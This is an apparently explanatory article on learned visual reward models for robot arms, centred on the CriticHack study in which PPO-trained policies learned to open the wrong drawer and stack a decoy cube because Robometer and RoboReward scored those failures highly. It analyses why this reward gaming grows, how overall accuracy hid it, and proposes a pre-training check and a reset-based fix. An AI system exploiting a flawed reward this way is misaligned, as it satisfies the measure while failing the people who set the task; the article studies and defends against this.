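Fang and colleagues used the learned score as an addition to a success signal. In simulation, the model scored progress after every five steps, and the reward was

r = success + (5 ÷ T) × score

where T is the maximum number of steps. An episode contains at most T ÷ 5 scores, each no higher than 1, so together they can add at most 1, the same as one success. A policy that fools the reward model for a whole episode without finishing therefore can't earn more than one that succeeds.

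Even with the limit, an arm can earn more by waiting. If success ends the episode, an arm that stays at a score of 0.9 until the last moment and then finishes earns about 1.9 before discounting, while one that finishes immediately earns little more than 1.

With PPO on simulated tasks, adding the score worked as well as or better than rewarding success alone. On a Franka arm trained with DSRL, it raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so these gains of two and three successes could easily be chance.

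### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (October 2026) is the most careful test so far of what a policy learns from such scores. Its main task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator provided both measurements, which the reward models had no access to.

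All training runs in the next table started from the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations but not from a learned reward. It succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Each run trained the policy with PPO for 5,040 episodes, and the researchers then tested the trained policy from 512 random seeds. The completion reward was the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

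| Reward used in training | Runs | Success, points | Wrong drawer, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published step-by-step reward | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are between 3 and 5 points, so the last row shows no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. These failures increased in every run with a learned reward. Since the task, the starting policy and the algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the increase.

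The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the completion reward. Success also rose, to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the completion reward, so Robometer would have appeared to work if judged by success rate alone.

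### Why the failure became more common

Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy produces behaviour i with probability pᵢ and the new one with probability qᵢ, the quantity to maximise is

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where rᵢ is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another can't help, so rᵢ − β log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ) must be the same for all of them. Solving for qᵢ gives

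qᵢ = pᵢ × exp(rᵢ ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is large, optimisation is weak, and exp(rᵢ ÷ β) is close to 1 + rᵢ ÷ β. The formula then becomes approximately

qᵢ = pᵢ × [1 + (rᵢ − average score) ÷ β]

A behaviour becomes more common if it scores above the average of the behaviours it competes with. It doesn't have to score above success.

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's average score was .64 for the 88 successes and .61 for the 72 wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was only .32, because the other 352 attempts mostly achieved nothing and averaged about .18. Successes were therefore .32 above the average and wrong-drawer failures .29 above it, so both should grow. Treating every attempt as if it had the average score for its type gives these shares:

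| Outcome | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 58.5% | 47.4% |

PPO limited the size of each update but didn't maximise this exact quantity. Fine-tuning can also create new behaviour, while the formula only changes how often existing behaviour occurs. The formula still gave a good rough estimate of the results. Reweighting the individual attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Over eight Robometer runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

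Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. The researchers also tested restricted training that could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In that setting, Robometer tended to score the wrong drawer higher than the right one. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, so monitoring the success rate would have caught the fault.

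### How overall accuracy hid the fault

A common measure of a reward model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets .5. Robometer got .850 on the starting policy's attempts, which looks good.

The figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Against attempts that achieved little, successes scored higher .914 of the time, but against wrong-drawer failures only .539 of the time, barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, so the overall figure was

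0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, the overall figure would still have been about .76.

The researchers also used Robometer to rescore stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than attempts that opened the top one (.60). Robometer's score evidently depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B had the same fault.

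This is a practical example of Fluri and colleagues' theorem that a small test error doesn't guarantee a good policy. It also limits what we can conclude from RoboReward's correlation of 0.83, which came from comparing models at different stages of training on three simulated tasks. Average accuracy is useful for rejecting a poor reward model, but it is little help in detecting a particular mistake that a policy can learn to repeat.

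### A check before training

Because the formula needs only the starting policy's behaviour, an engineer can apply it before spending anything on training:

1. Run the starting policy, 120 to 512 times in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator or by watching the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

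*CriticHack* applied this check to nine combinations of task, policy and reward, and all nine predictions were correct. The researchers made seven of them before training.

Four of those seven came from a second task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Three of the four tested Robometer with different arrangements of the cubes, and the other tested a repaired version of its reward. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. Scores for stacking the decoy therefore had to be compared with scores for successful stacks, not with scores across all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there.

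With a nearly red decoy in the second position, wrong stacks scored .67 and correct ones .55, so the check predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong stacks. It raised them from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the cubes swapped places, correct stacks scored higher, the check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. They fell by the same amount in the third arrangement, where the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores for stacking the blue cube, so stacking the cube in the target's position scored higher overall.

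The same reward model, robot and instruction therefore produced opposite results depending on the positions of two cubes. An engineer who tested only the second arrangement would have had good reason to trust Robometer.

The check requires some judgement about which attempts to compare with wrong stacks, since comparing them with all attempts would have raised a false alarm in the second arrangement. The check also covers only failures that the engineer thinks to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss a trick that first appears halfway through training.

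### Removing credit for the wrong object

The researchers found a fix that needs no labels, at least in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction didn't mention it, the new images show that drawer closed.

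On the drawer task, this repair lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. On the physical Franka, the repaired reward reduced wrong-drawer failures from 24.2% of trials to 10.8%, with no loss of success. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

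Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

If the arm knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before the reward model receives the image. The reward therefore can't discourage side effects on other objects unless the engineer adds a separate term for them. The method also needs a simulator that can restore object positions, so it doesn't work for training directly on a real robot.

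The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the hardware test covers only the drawer, with three runs per reward. Both tasks require telling similar objects apart, a known weakness of vision-language models. Wrong-object failures cannot occur in a task with only one object. Even in these two tasks, such failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 settings under the restricted kind of training.

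### Less engineering, harder inspection

The main argument for a visual reward model is that it can serve many tasks. A new task requires only a sentence describing it, whereas a hand-written reward requires object positions, several terms and a round of tuning. On a physical robot, the realistic alternatives are a person who judges each attempt or a classifier trained for that one task. The WidowX results suggest that a general model can already do much of the judging. The possible gain is clearest in cloth folding, where hardly any early attempts succeed and it is difficult to write a formula that scores a half-folded shirt.

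With a learned visual reward, someone still has to choose how to combine the score with penalties, which probability counts as success, and when an episode ends. How the total reward for waiting compares with the total for finishing matters just as much as it does with a hand-written reward. Images also leave out some information. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact force or grasp stability, so it can miss a bad grip until the object visibly slips.

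Errors are easier to find in code than in a learned reward model. The completion reward in the drawer experiment was one line that used the middle drawer's position. If a programmer had typed the upper drawer by mistake, a colleague could have spotted the error by reading that line. Nobody can check Robometer's four billion parameters by reading them, and the researchers found the fault only because they had measured which drawer moved. The hand-written success test still accepted a thrown package, but anyone who read the test could see why.

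Errors in a shared model also spread more widely than errors in a hand-written reward, which affect one task. Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documents the model as part of LeRobot, a public robot-learning library, so the same confusion between drawers can affect every team that downloads it. One correction to the model would likewise help all of them. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on videos of the right action applied to the wrong object. Robometer's training already included mismatched instructions and videos, but evidently not enough pairs that differed only in the object.

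A short hand-written reward is still the safer choice for a simulated task where code can read the relevant positions, and it produced the larger gain in success on the drawer task. When those positions aren't available to code, a learned score is often the only practical source of dense feedback. In that case, it makes sense to keep an independent success signal and to label a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts before training on the score.
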